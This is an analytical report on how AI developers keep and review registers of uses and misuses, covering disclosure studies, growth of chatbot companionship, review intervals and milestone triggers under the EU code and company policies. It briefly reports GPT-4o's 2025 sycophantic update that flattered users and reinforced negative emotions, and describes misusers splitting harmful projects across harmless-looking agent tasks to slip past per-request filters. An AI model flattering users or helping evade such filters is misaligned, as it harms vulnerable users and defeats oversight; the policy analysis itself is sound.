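A few of the newer practices hardly resemble older crimes. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings and used those voices to appeal to Congress for gun control. Some political candidates used copies of their own voices to address voters in languages they presumably did not speak. Marchal and colleagues note that such uses often don't violate any content policy, so the developer may have no recorded decision about them.

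For ordinary fraud, a reviewer short of time should probably recheck the fields of existing entries before another brainstorm about new crimes.

### Comparing stated risks with recorded incidents

OpenAI is one company, but Rao and colleagues studied the many developers who share models on Hugging Face. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for details in place.

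The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including copies. Malicious use made up 4% of these mentions, compared with 17% of the risks researchers listed in academic work and 22% of recorded harms. Overreliance on AI, together with loss of human agency, made up 0.6% of developers' mentions, 7% of the risks researchers listed and 2% of recorded harms.

These figures compare emphasis, which only loosely reflects what developers foresaw. A developer who lists forty kinds of bias and one kind of fraud has still foreseen the fraud. The incidents also involve many systems that have no card on Hugging Face. The copying is more revealing, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. A developer who copies the section from an older model is relying on a single, old analysis of a different model.

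Allmendinger and colleagues come closer to testing foresight because they compare what a company disclosed before an incident with what it disclosed afterwards. US securities law requires listed companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed an AI system involved in an incident. Of their 9,001 incidents, 1,901 had suitable filings both before and after.

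An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of 24 risk types and did the same for each passage about AI risk in the filings. A smaller model independently recoded a tenth of the incidents. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, and agreed with the main coder at 0.92 and 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The results for the 1,901 incidents were as follows:

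| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not disclosed it before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it in the next filing, or reported the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

The missing half is spread unevenly across types of risk. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 33% of system failures, such as a driver-assistance system crashing a car, or in 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation. The figure was 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Across all types, the undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

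Most of that fall did not come from companies learning from their own incidents. The researchers found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% in the first quarter of 2024. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. After the release of ChatGPT, companies seem to have started describing the dangers commonly associated with AI, whether or not they had had such incidents themselves.

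Many of the disclosures are also vague. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed both before and after the incident, the main coder found a specific description of the harm in 46 and only a general one in 43. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as advance disclosure of its Bing chatbot making things up. As with OpenAI's list, the result depends on how broad the categories are. If a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, the share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed drops from 50% to 26%.

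The biggest difficulty is that a securities filing may leave out risks that a use and misuse register or a safety framework would include. A company may have had scam advertisements in its register for years and left them out of its filings because they cost it little. Allmendinger and colleagues note that US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. An incident in the bottom right of the table may therefore not have surprised anyone inside the company.

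The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Misuse accounts for 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 incidents, mainly because many misuse records don't name a company that provided or deployed the AI. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether foundation model developers foresee misuse.

It is better evidence about what happens to a list that companies have to update regularly. They file annual reports and most add quarterly ones, yet of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type was missing from their reports beforehand, only 99 led companies to add it. Some of the others were probably too small to matter to investors. Even so, a company can evidently revise a document every year without adding the risks that its own incidents have exposed.

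### Companionship, a use that grew after release

Knowing about past crimes doesn't help us anticipate the widower's case, because he isn't committing a crime. OpenAI had expected dialogue agents in February 2019, and Solaiman and colleagues listed chatbots as a form of entertainment that November. A register with that entry would have identified the use correctly but greatly underestimated the harm.

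*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to 3.8% in April 2025. Both series shifted around 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. These figures give only a rough idea of how use grew, because people who post on the forum aren't typical users and some may be discussing a practice they have only read about. But the paper used the same method on the same forum throughout, so the direction of the change is fairly credible.

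Individual users also changed how they used chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on 331 people who answered two surveys and were still using chatbots at the second. The number who described using them for companionship rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). New users cannot explain the increase, since both surveys covered the same people, but the figures leave out anyone who stopped using chatbots between surveys. The study also links sustained chatbot companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with other people.

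*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) suggests how this happens. People often start getting emotional support from a general chatbot while using it for a task. The widower might begin by asking for help with a letter to the pension office about his wife's death, then keep talking after the letter is finished. A developer that looked only for people seeking a companion would miss him, because he came for help with a letter.

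Estimates of the current scale of emotional use of chatbots vary considerably. The same paper cites company reports in which about 3% of interactions with general chatbots involve emotional support. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) cites a Washington Post analysis in which around 10% of ChatGPT conversations seemed to be about emotions, a wider category. Surveys of people produce higher figures than counts of conversations. In surveys collected in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and 16% had used AI for companionship. These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but putting them in date order wouldn't show a trend.

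People's use of a chatbot can change in ways its developer did not expect, as OpenAI found in 2025. On 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and reinforce negative emotions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) mentions emotional over-reliance among the resulting safety concerns. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that people were bringing intimate problems to the chatbot, "something we didn't see as much even a year ago", and that it had not made this use a priority.

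OpenAI may not have seen this use earlier because there was less of it or because nobody was looking. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was at one point not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Reddit figures suggest that the use did grow, but they can't show how much of it OpenAI could have found earlier.

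The use has since led several US states to sue OpenAI, in 2026, over harm they allege ChatGPT did to its users. The usage studies neither prove nor refute these allegations, since they measure how common a use is and not what ChatGPT did to a particular person. If the cases make internal documents public, those may show when the company first listed this use and how seriously it took it.

### Telling a missed case from a new one

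A developer could learn more about its own foresight than any of these studies can. It would need to keep a dated copy of the register that nobody can edit, because people readily believe they expected whatever happened. It would also need to keep the model version the register described.

When a new misuse appears, the team can try it on the old version of the model. If it fails there, the model has changed. If it works, the misuse was possible from the start, though that alone doesn't prove the team should have foreseen it. GPT-3 could hold a conversation in 2020, but far fewer people could talk to it than to ChatGPT, so the test has to reproduce the original price, interface and access rules as well as the model.

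The team can then ask whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. It can look for precedents from before the register's date, such as an incident involving a competitor. It can also give outsiders only the documents that existed on that date and ask them to write their own list. The outsiders must not know what happened next, which is hard to arrange for a famous case. If a use grows gradually, like companionship, the team needs to measure it the same way at both dates, because changing the classifier can by itself make usage appear to rise.

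Suppose a developer adds 40 misuses to its register in the year after release. Of these, 25 already worked on the original version under the original conditions, and the other 15 depended on something that changed later. Outsiders given the original documents list 15 of the first 25, so the first team should probably have found those. The remaining ten were possible at release but hard to foresee. A better first analysis might therefore have caught 15 of the 40, and the developer would have needed a later review to find the rest.

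## Reviews set by the calendar

A developer can make sure that a later review happens by setting its date in advance. A calendar review is due even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it helps with changes that nobody reports, such as the retailer's staff gradually asking the chatbot for more than draft replies.

A fixed date also makes the review harder to postpone when more urgent work comes up. The product manager who owns the customer-service entry probably has a launch to prepare and could easily put off rereading the register for another month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, gives a similar reason for publishing safety goals, which Anthropic hopes will push staff to do work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

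### Current intervals

The table lists the review intervals in the Berkeley profile, the EU code of practice and Anthropic's policy. Only the Berkeley rule covers the register of uses and misuses. Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Rule | What the developer reviews | Interval | Who follows it | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
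| Barrett and colleagues, Govern 1.5 | The list of uses and misuses | "At least annually", given as an example | Any developer that chooses to | A planned milestone brings the review forward |
| European Commission, code of practice, Measure 1.3 | The safety framework, and whether the company has kept to it | Every 12 months, starting when the model goes on the market | Companies that have signed the code and provide a model with systemic risk | Reasonable grounds to think the framework is failing bring the assessment forward |
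| European Commission, code of practice, Measure 7.6 | The report on a model's systemic risks | At least every six months | The same companies, for their most capable models on the market | No update is due if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer |
| Anthropic, section 3.1 | Catastrophic risks across its models | Every three to six months | Anthropic | A significantly more capable model calls for a separate analysis in between |
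| Anthropic, section 4 | Whether it followed the policy's main procedures | About once a year, by an outside reviewer | Anthropic | None stated |

Signing the EU code is voluntary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a company that follows the code is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act, though it may comply in another way. Anthropic's review intervals are voluntary commitments, and it handles legal requirements, such as those of California's SB 53, in separate documents.

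Binding law can be less specific than these voluntary rules. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management process with "regular systematic review and updating", but lets them decide what "regular" means. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

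Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess whether its safety framework suits the way it develops and releases models now and the way it expects to do so over the next 12 months. The signatory must also list each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, and explain why. An assessment can therefore identify failures to correct even if it does not lead to a new version of the framework.

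The six-month rule in Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, in which a signatory explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. To update the report, the signatory must repeat the full risk assessment, starting with the identification of systemic risks, though it may keep the parts that still hold. It must also describe again how people have used the model and how the signatory expects them to use it. This update is the closest the code comes to a periodic review of uses.

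These exemptions can let changes in use go unreviewed. If the letter-writing chatbot were capable enough for the code to apply, and the developer had not changed it since March, it would be exempt from the six-month update in September even if many more people were using it for emotional support by then. The code treats a material change in use as a reason to update the report early, but somebody has to notice the change first. A calendar review is meant to catch changes that nobody has noticed.

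The six-month rule applies only to a company's most capable models, so older models can also fall outside it. A cheaper model may still be good enough for fraud.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic then takes the full six months to publish the next report, a change just after the coverage date might not be reported for about seven months. The separate analyses shorten this delay for a significantly more capable model, but not for a new use of an old one.

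Anthropic published its first Risk Report under this system in February 2026 and another in August. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July without a fixed timetable. Some revisions addressed points that readers or staff had raised, which would have waited much longer under an annual schedule.

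### Reasons given for the numbers

None of these documents shows why its review interval is the right length. Barrett and colleagues give no reason for twelve months, and neither EU measure explains its interval.

The EU intervals at least match the periods that companies have to look ahead. The annual framework assessment covers the next 12 months, and the Model Report describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six. Each review is therefore supposed to remain useful until the next one. The timetable is consistent, but reviewing every nine months and looking nine months ahead would be equally consistent.

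The experts who led the drafting of the code recommended that the Commission review it at regular intervals, "such as every 2 years", so that companies would know when to expect changes. They would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. A predictable schedule also helps a company's own staff, since a security specialist can keep a week free in November if she knows about a review in June.

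Only Anthropic has cited its experience with an old interval as the reason for changing it. Its original policy called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In its October 2024 account of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late. Staff had used the extra time to improve their elicitation, the methods used to get a model to show its full ability. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

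This is a reason to allow more than three months, but it doesn't show that six months is better than five or nine. Anthropic also had an interest in relaxing the deadline it was judging, and that deadline was for laboratory tests, which may take far longer than checking a register. The 2026 policy replaced that schedule with Risk Reports every three to six months, and gives no reason for the new range.

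Under the EU code, signatories run lighter tests between full assessments. They choose when to run these tests, may define the points by elapsed time, and must justify the choice in their safety frameworks. A developer could reasonably hold itself to the same requirement and write down its reason for reviewing the register every twelve months or every four.

### Calculating an interval: an illustration

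The figures in this calculation are invented. They show how a developer could choose an interval by weighing the cost of reviews against the harm from cases that nobody has recorded yet.

Let T be the time between reviews in years, and let c be the cost of one review. The developer then spends c/T a year on reviews. New cases arrive at a steady rate of r a year. A case that arrives just after a review waits for the whole interval, and one that arrives just before the next review hardly waits at all, so the average wait is T/2. If each unrecorded case does harm worth h a year, the total is:

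yearly cost = c/T + r·h·T/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where a small change in T makes no difference to it, which means that c/T² equals r·h/2. Solving for T gives:

T = √(2c/(r·h))

Suppose a review costs $40,000, six new cases arrive each year, and each does $10,000 of harm a year until someone records it. The best interval is the square root of 80/60, or 1.15 years (about 14 months). If four times as many cases arrive, 24 a year, the interval only halves, to about seven months, because of the square root.

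The next table gives the total yearly cost for some round intervals.

| Interval | Six new cases a year | 24 new cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $167,500 | $190,000 |
| 6 months | $95,000 | $140,000 |
| 12 months | $70,000 | $160,000 |
| 24 months | $80,000 | $260,000 |

With six new cases a year, an annual review is only about 1% worse than the ideal interval of 14 months. With 24 new cases a year, a review every six months is similarly close to the ideal. A developer can therefore round the review interval without losing much, but would lose more by keeping an annual review after new cases had quadrupled.

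Monitoring can replace some reviews. If it catches three quarters of the 24 new cases as soon as they arrive, only six are left for the review to find, and the best interval returns to 14 months. This assumes that the missed cases are no worse than the others, but they may well be, because adversaries try to avoid detection. If each of the six does $40,000 of harm a year instead of $10,000, the best interval drops back to seven months, the same as without monitoring.

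### Rare harms and unknown rates

The formula uses the average harm per case, which can be very misleading when a few cases cause most of the harm. If 99 of 100 new cases each cause $1,000 of harm a year and the other causes $901,000, the average is $10,000, so with six cases a year the formula still gives 14 months.

If a developer has seen only 20 of these cases, there is an 80% chance that none of them was the expensive kind. The developer would then estimate the average harm at $1,000 and calculate a review interval of nearly four years.

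Even a correct average can be a poor guide, because it treats one enormous loss as equal to many small ones. A company might absorb a hundred mistaken refunds but not survive contributing to a major disaster, and the money saved on reviews couldn't compensate the victims. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily while a case goes unrecorded. An attack that shuts down a hospital may do most of its damage in a day. Shortening the interval from twelve months to six would help only if the extra review fell before the attack. For harms like this, the developer has to look for the misuse before releasing the capability.

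The rate of new cases is also hard to know, since the developer learns it mainly from its own reviews. If the review finds only three of the six new cases each year, the formula gives about 20 months instead of 14, so a team that misses cases would conclude that it should review less often. The team can guard against this by comparing the cases it adds with an independent source, such as incidents at competitors, and by treating a review that finds nothing as a possible failure of the search.

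New cases don't arrive evenly either. They probably come fastest in the weeks after a release, when many people try the model for the first time, but the formula spreads them evenly over the year.

I don't expect any developer to know these numbers well enough to choose between 11 months and 13. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumption an interval depends on, and what would have to change to justify a different interval.

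### Whether a year is short enough

Barrett and colleagues published version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile, with its annual interval, in January 2025. AI development has sped up since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). At that rate, a year now brings about as much progress as two years did when the Berkeley group wrote version 1.1.

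*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or because those models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

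A developer that wants the same amount of progress between reviews as in early 2025 would need to shorten a twelve-month interval to six months if the pace doubled. The formula shortens the interval less because it also counts the cost of the extra reviews. In the example with six new cases a year, doubling the rate of new cases shortens the best interval from 14 months to about ten. Across METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9, the best interval would go from 13 months down to eight.

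Both calculations assume that new uses and misuses appear in proportion to capability, but METR did not measure this relationship. The history of misuse gives some reason to doubt it, since most recorded cases were old crimes committed with new tools, and many did not need advanced capabilities. A better model may mainly change the harm and evidence fields of existing entries in the register. Those fields still need checking, so faster progress is a reason to review more often even if it adds few new entries.

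Under the Berkeley rule, a company that releases several models a year and treats each release as a milestone will never reach the twelve-month limit. The limit matters most for a model its developer has not updated, because its users and competing models still change.

For companies at the frontier, METR's finding is mainly a reason to make sure milestone reviews cover the register. For an older model in wide use, the developer should consider how fast its users and their habits are changing. I think twelve months is too long for a chatbot that millions of people use, given how much emotional use seems to have grown within individual years. For a small model with a few stable business customers, a year may be ample.

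Even a six-monthly schedule can leave important judgements open for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August assessment of the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Although Anthropic met its own publication schedule, this outside opinion on one of the report's central judgements only became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July.

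### Misuse that unfolds over time

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a different objection to fixed intervals. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human supervision. People who misuse agents usually try to hide it. They can break a harmful project into tasks that look harmless, or divide it among several agents, so that a filter that checks requests one at a time doesn't block any of them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that outside evaluators are poorly placed to detect misuse that develops over a long period, because these evaluators test the models "only at set intervals".

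Their article opens with a low-stakes experiment that shows how slowly such problems can appear. Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude seemed to do well at first, finding suppliers and stocking the drinks employees asked for. By the end of the month it had lost money, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts and it failed to recognise that they were exploiting its prices. An improved version later did much better in the same office, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. An evaluation in the first week, or one with only Anthropic's staff as customers, could easily have missed these failures.

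The criticism applies to mandatory outside evaluations under the EU rules, not to a developer's review of its own register. The code also addresses it by combining fixed dates with continuous duties. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, using lighter tests, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents. If the results are worrying, they must assess the risk in more depth. Measure 3.5 suggests collecting feedback from users, watching public forums, and analysing records of use in ways that protect privacy. It also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, so outside testing can continue between formal evaluations.

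This answers the claim that nobody is looking between scheduled reviews, but it doesn't fully answer the harder point about misuse that looks harmless at every step. A company that monitors its own model may see only one part of an operation that uses three companies' agents. The monitoring the code requires also concerns systemic risks, so a signatory could comply without looking for ordinary fraud.

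More frequent reviews alone would not solve this problem. Suppose a fraudster uses the letter-writing chatbot to befriend a pensioner. For eight months the letters are about gardening and grandchildren, and then one asks for a loan. A team that reviews only the past month's activity each month will see friendly letters eight times. A team that meets once a year but traces reported losses back through the full history of the accounts involved has a better chance of recognising the method.

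The developer therefore has to decide how far back each review should go, as well as how often to hold one. A monthly check might cover the past year for the few accounts that victims have complained about, and only the past month for everything else. Keeping records for longer makes this easier, but it also means holding more of people's private letters, including the widower's.

### The cost of reviewing too often

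METR's work at Anthropic occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. A team that repeated such an assessment every quarter would have only two weeks between assessments. Few reviews of a register would need so much work, but a review that involves interviewing users, searching for missing cases and rerunning tests on old entries may easily take several weeks.

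Anthropic's February Risk Report is more than 100 pages long. In the August report, the part on misaligned models alone runs from page 17 to past page 80. When the company introduced coverage dates in July, it said they would make it easier to be thorough without having to add very recent changes at short notice. This makes the reports more careful but up to a month less current.

People also respond to frequent deadlines by doing less each time. A team that goes through 80 entries in a two-hour meeting has 90 seconds for each one. It will probably confirm most of them unchanged, and after a few such meetings its members may come to expect that. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, listed companies were slow to add the risks their incidents had exposed, even though they reported frequently. The study can't show that frequent reporting caused the delay.

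An outside check that reviews happen on schedule would not show whether the reviewed entries are correct. Anthropic's annual compliance review looks at whether the company followed its procedures, and the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review. A reviewer with that task could confirm that 80 entries had new dates without checking whether any entry was correct.

The EU code lets signatories reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate", which sensibly spares them from redoing tests whose results can't have changed. However, somebody has to check that a part is still appropriate, and a hurried team can just assume it. For the fraud entry, "no change" means little unless the owner has at least looked at recent complaints and tried the old test on the current model.

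A developer can save effort without weakening the review by using different intervals for different parts of the register. In the invented example, the whole register costs $40,000 to review, and the best single interval, 14 months, gives a total cost of about $69,000 a year. If fraud and other fast-changing misuses account for three quarters of the harm from new cases, but the team can review them for $10,000, the formula gives eight months for these entries and two years for the rest, and the total falls to $60,000. A developer that follows the Berkeley rule would still review the rest every year, which would bring the total to $67,500. That is slightly less than with the single interval, and the team would review the fraud entries every eight months instead of every 14.

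## Reviews set by development and release milestones

A milestone review is tied to a decision the developer is about to make, so the team examines a change before anyone can use it. A review set by the calendar can come months afterward. Suppose the team behind the letter-writing chatbot reviews its fraud entries in May, on the eight-month schedule, and connects the chatbot to email in June. The next scheduled review falls in January, seven months after fraudsters could first send messages through the chatbot.

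### From planning to retirement

The table follows the chatbot through its life. The choices are widest at the start, when the team knows least about the model.

| Milestone | New information | Entries it can change | Decision still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Likely customers; experience with similar models | All of them, since most are still forecasts | Whether to build the model, and for whom |
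| Before a large training run | Planned data, computing power and methods; tests of earlier versions | Misuses that depend on an ability the run may add | Whether to start, and which data to leave out |
| After training | First tests of the finished model | The model's contribution and the evidence, in almost every entry | Further training, or not releasing the model |
| Before internal use | Which staff and programs will use it, and what it can reach | Misuse by employees; damage to the company's own systems | Who gets access, with what permissions |
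| Before release | Tests of the safeguards; final price, interface and terms | Access and decision fields, including those for beneficial uses | Whether to release it, to whom and with what limits |
| Wider access | Records and complaints from the first users | Uses nobody planned; misuses that need many accounts | How fast to expand, and limits on new accounts |
| New tools or features | What the model can now do or reach | Access and contribution fields | Whether to add the tool, and for which customers |
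| Downloadable weights | How easily others can remove the safeguards | Every entry that relies on monitoring or closing accounts | Whether to publish the weights |
| Retirement | Who still depends on the model | Beneficial uses; misuses likely to move to its successor | Notice period, replacement, and which records to keep |

Some choices are hard to change after training. For example, leaving out a set of training data once a run has finished means training the model again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, therefore proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. Because the proposal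 applies to continuing a run, a long run offers several chances to stop. In August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of this type while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The list of milestones should include a model's retirement, which is easy to leave off because it seems to end the risk. Retirement may end the fraud, or the fraudsters may move to the next model. The widower loses something he talks to every evening, so his entry should include how much warning he gets.

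### Why downloadable weights are different

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. The company can slow down or close a suspicious account, or switch off the email connection, when the chatbot runs on its own servers, but not when someone runs a downloaded copy. Removing the weights from a download site only stops new downloads from that site. A fraudster can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests.

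In the fraud entry, the company decided to forbid the misuse and monitor for it. Once the model is published, the company can't monitor people who run their own copies, and the ban is very hard to enforce against them. The review before publication is therefore the last one that can restrict access. After later reviews, the company may still warn banks or keep the next version private, but it can't take the published model away from anyone.

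The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping the weights private at first as one way to expand access in stages. This lets the developer do an extra review with better evidence. Six months of use on its own servers would show how people misuse the chatbot while the company can still decide against publishing the weights. Those records would come from a model with its safeguards in place, so the team also has to test a version without them.

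Retirement is also a less meaningful milestone for such a model. Under the code, monitoring after release lasts until the company stops making the model available, but copies can remain in use for years after that.

### Trigger points in the EU code

Measure 1.2 of the code combines frequent light tests with occasional full assessments. It covers only systemic risks, but a developer could review a register of use and misuse cases in the same way.

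The light tests may be automated and needn't meet the code's full standards of rigour. Signatories run them at trigger points, which they may define by:

- elapsed time;
- training compute, the computing power that goes into building the model;
- stage of development;
- user access, such as opening the model to the public;
- run-time compute, the computing power the model uses to answer;
- affordances, meaning what the model is able to act on, such as a browser or an email account.

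Using several types of trigger makes it harder to miss a change. For example, a rule based only on training compute would not prompt a test when the developer gives an existing model more time to think about each answer or connects it to email, because neither change affects training compute.

A poor result on a light test does not automatically lead to a full assessment, because the signatory may decide only to investigate more widely or more closely. If a model completed four of 50 hacking tasks in March and 19 in June, after the developer added a browser, the increase would seem a good reason for a full assessment, but the code sets no numerical threshold for one.

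A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, when it periodically updates the Model Report, and whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. It identifies and analyses the risks, then decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. A useful entry might read "this conclusion assumes that the model cannot send email". The team planning to connect the model to email would then know months ahead that it needed a new assessment.

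For a deliberate change such as this one, the signatory must finish the assessment and update the report before customers get the change. It may send the report to the EU's AI Office up to 15 business days late if the office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim version without delay. The office might therefore read the full reasoning three weeks after the launch. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

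### Similarly safe or safer models

Full assessments are expensive, so the code asks for less when a model closely resembles a "safe reference model". The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk. A model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- after identifying the model's risks, the signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
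- the model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk;
- the signatory knows of no difference in design, tools, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

The signatory still has to assess the model before release, but it does not need independent outside evaluators. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the signatory also does not have to update its report every six months. These exemptions are sensible for a smaller and cheaper version of a model that outsiders tested in the spring, since repeating their work would probably produce no new information.

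The danger is that small increases in capability add up over successive models. A model that qualifies in this way can become the reference for the next one once it has gone through its own assessment and the AI Office has its report. Samwald and colleagues set no limit on the length of such a chain. If each new model scores one point more than its reference on a hacking benchmark, and nobody regards one point as material, the eighth model will be eight points above the last one that outsiders tested. A signatory can avoid this by always comparing new models with that last tested model.

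The original reference model may also not have gone through the code's assessment. A model already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the signatory knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and the newer model can stay on the market in the meantime.

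Quick benchmarks also measure what a model can do but not how many people will use it. A free model with 50 million users could do more harm than an expensive one with the same score. But the code lists the number of users as a source of systemic risk, so a careful signatory would consider it under the third condition.

### The triggers companies use

Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment of dangerous capabilities after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so a run with twice the computing power and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic's changelog records no change to this rule until the company rewrote the policy in February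 2026.

Unlike a fixed date, a trigger set at a fourfold rise in effective compute comes sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's current policy gives a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute as an example of normal progress, and an 81-fold yearly rise as an example of double that pace. A fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months at the normal pace and less than four at double the pace.

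A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power goes out of date much faster than one set as a multiple of an earlier amount. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The code's lead drafters warned on artificialintelligenceact.eu that this figure may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models but could soon stop working as intended.

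Anthropic's current triggers for review depend on its own judgement. Besides its regular Risk Reports, it publishes a risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

A developer's judgement of one model can differ from its judgement of its whole research programme. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements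 can be true. But a developer that reviews only when a released model crosses a threshold would have seen no reason for a review that week.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, divides safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers severe harm, an internal advisory group also examines a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The group then advises the leadership on whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

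| Who | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of a significantly more capable model | A published analysis of that model's catastrophic risks |
| Anthropic | A decision that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks | The same, within 30 days |
| OpenAI | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | A review before the move |
| OpenAI | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation, proposed in guidelines that OpenAI is still turning into a framework |
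| Signatories of the EU code | Release, or a deliberate change that materially affects the case for accepting the risks | A full assessment of systemic risks before customers get the model or the change |

All these rules concern severe risks, not the full register. The developer also decides for itself what counts as "significantly" more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the Risk Reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

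### "Whichever comes first" on actual dates

The Berkeley rule does cover the register. Suppose the chatbot's developer last reviewed its register on 1 March 2026 and plans to add tool access on 10 June and begin a large training run on 1 October. Without milestones, the next review would be due by 1 March 2027. Tool access comes first, so the next review is due by 10 June 2026 and another by 1 October.

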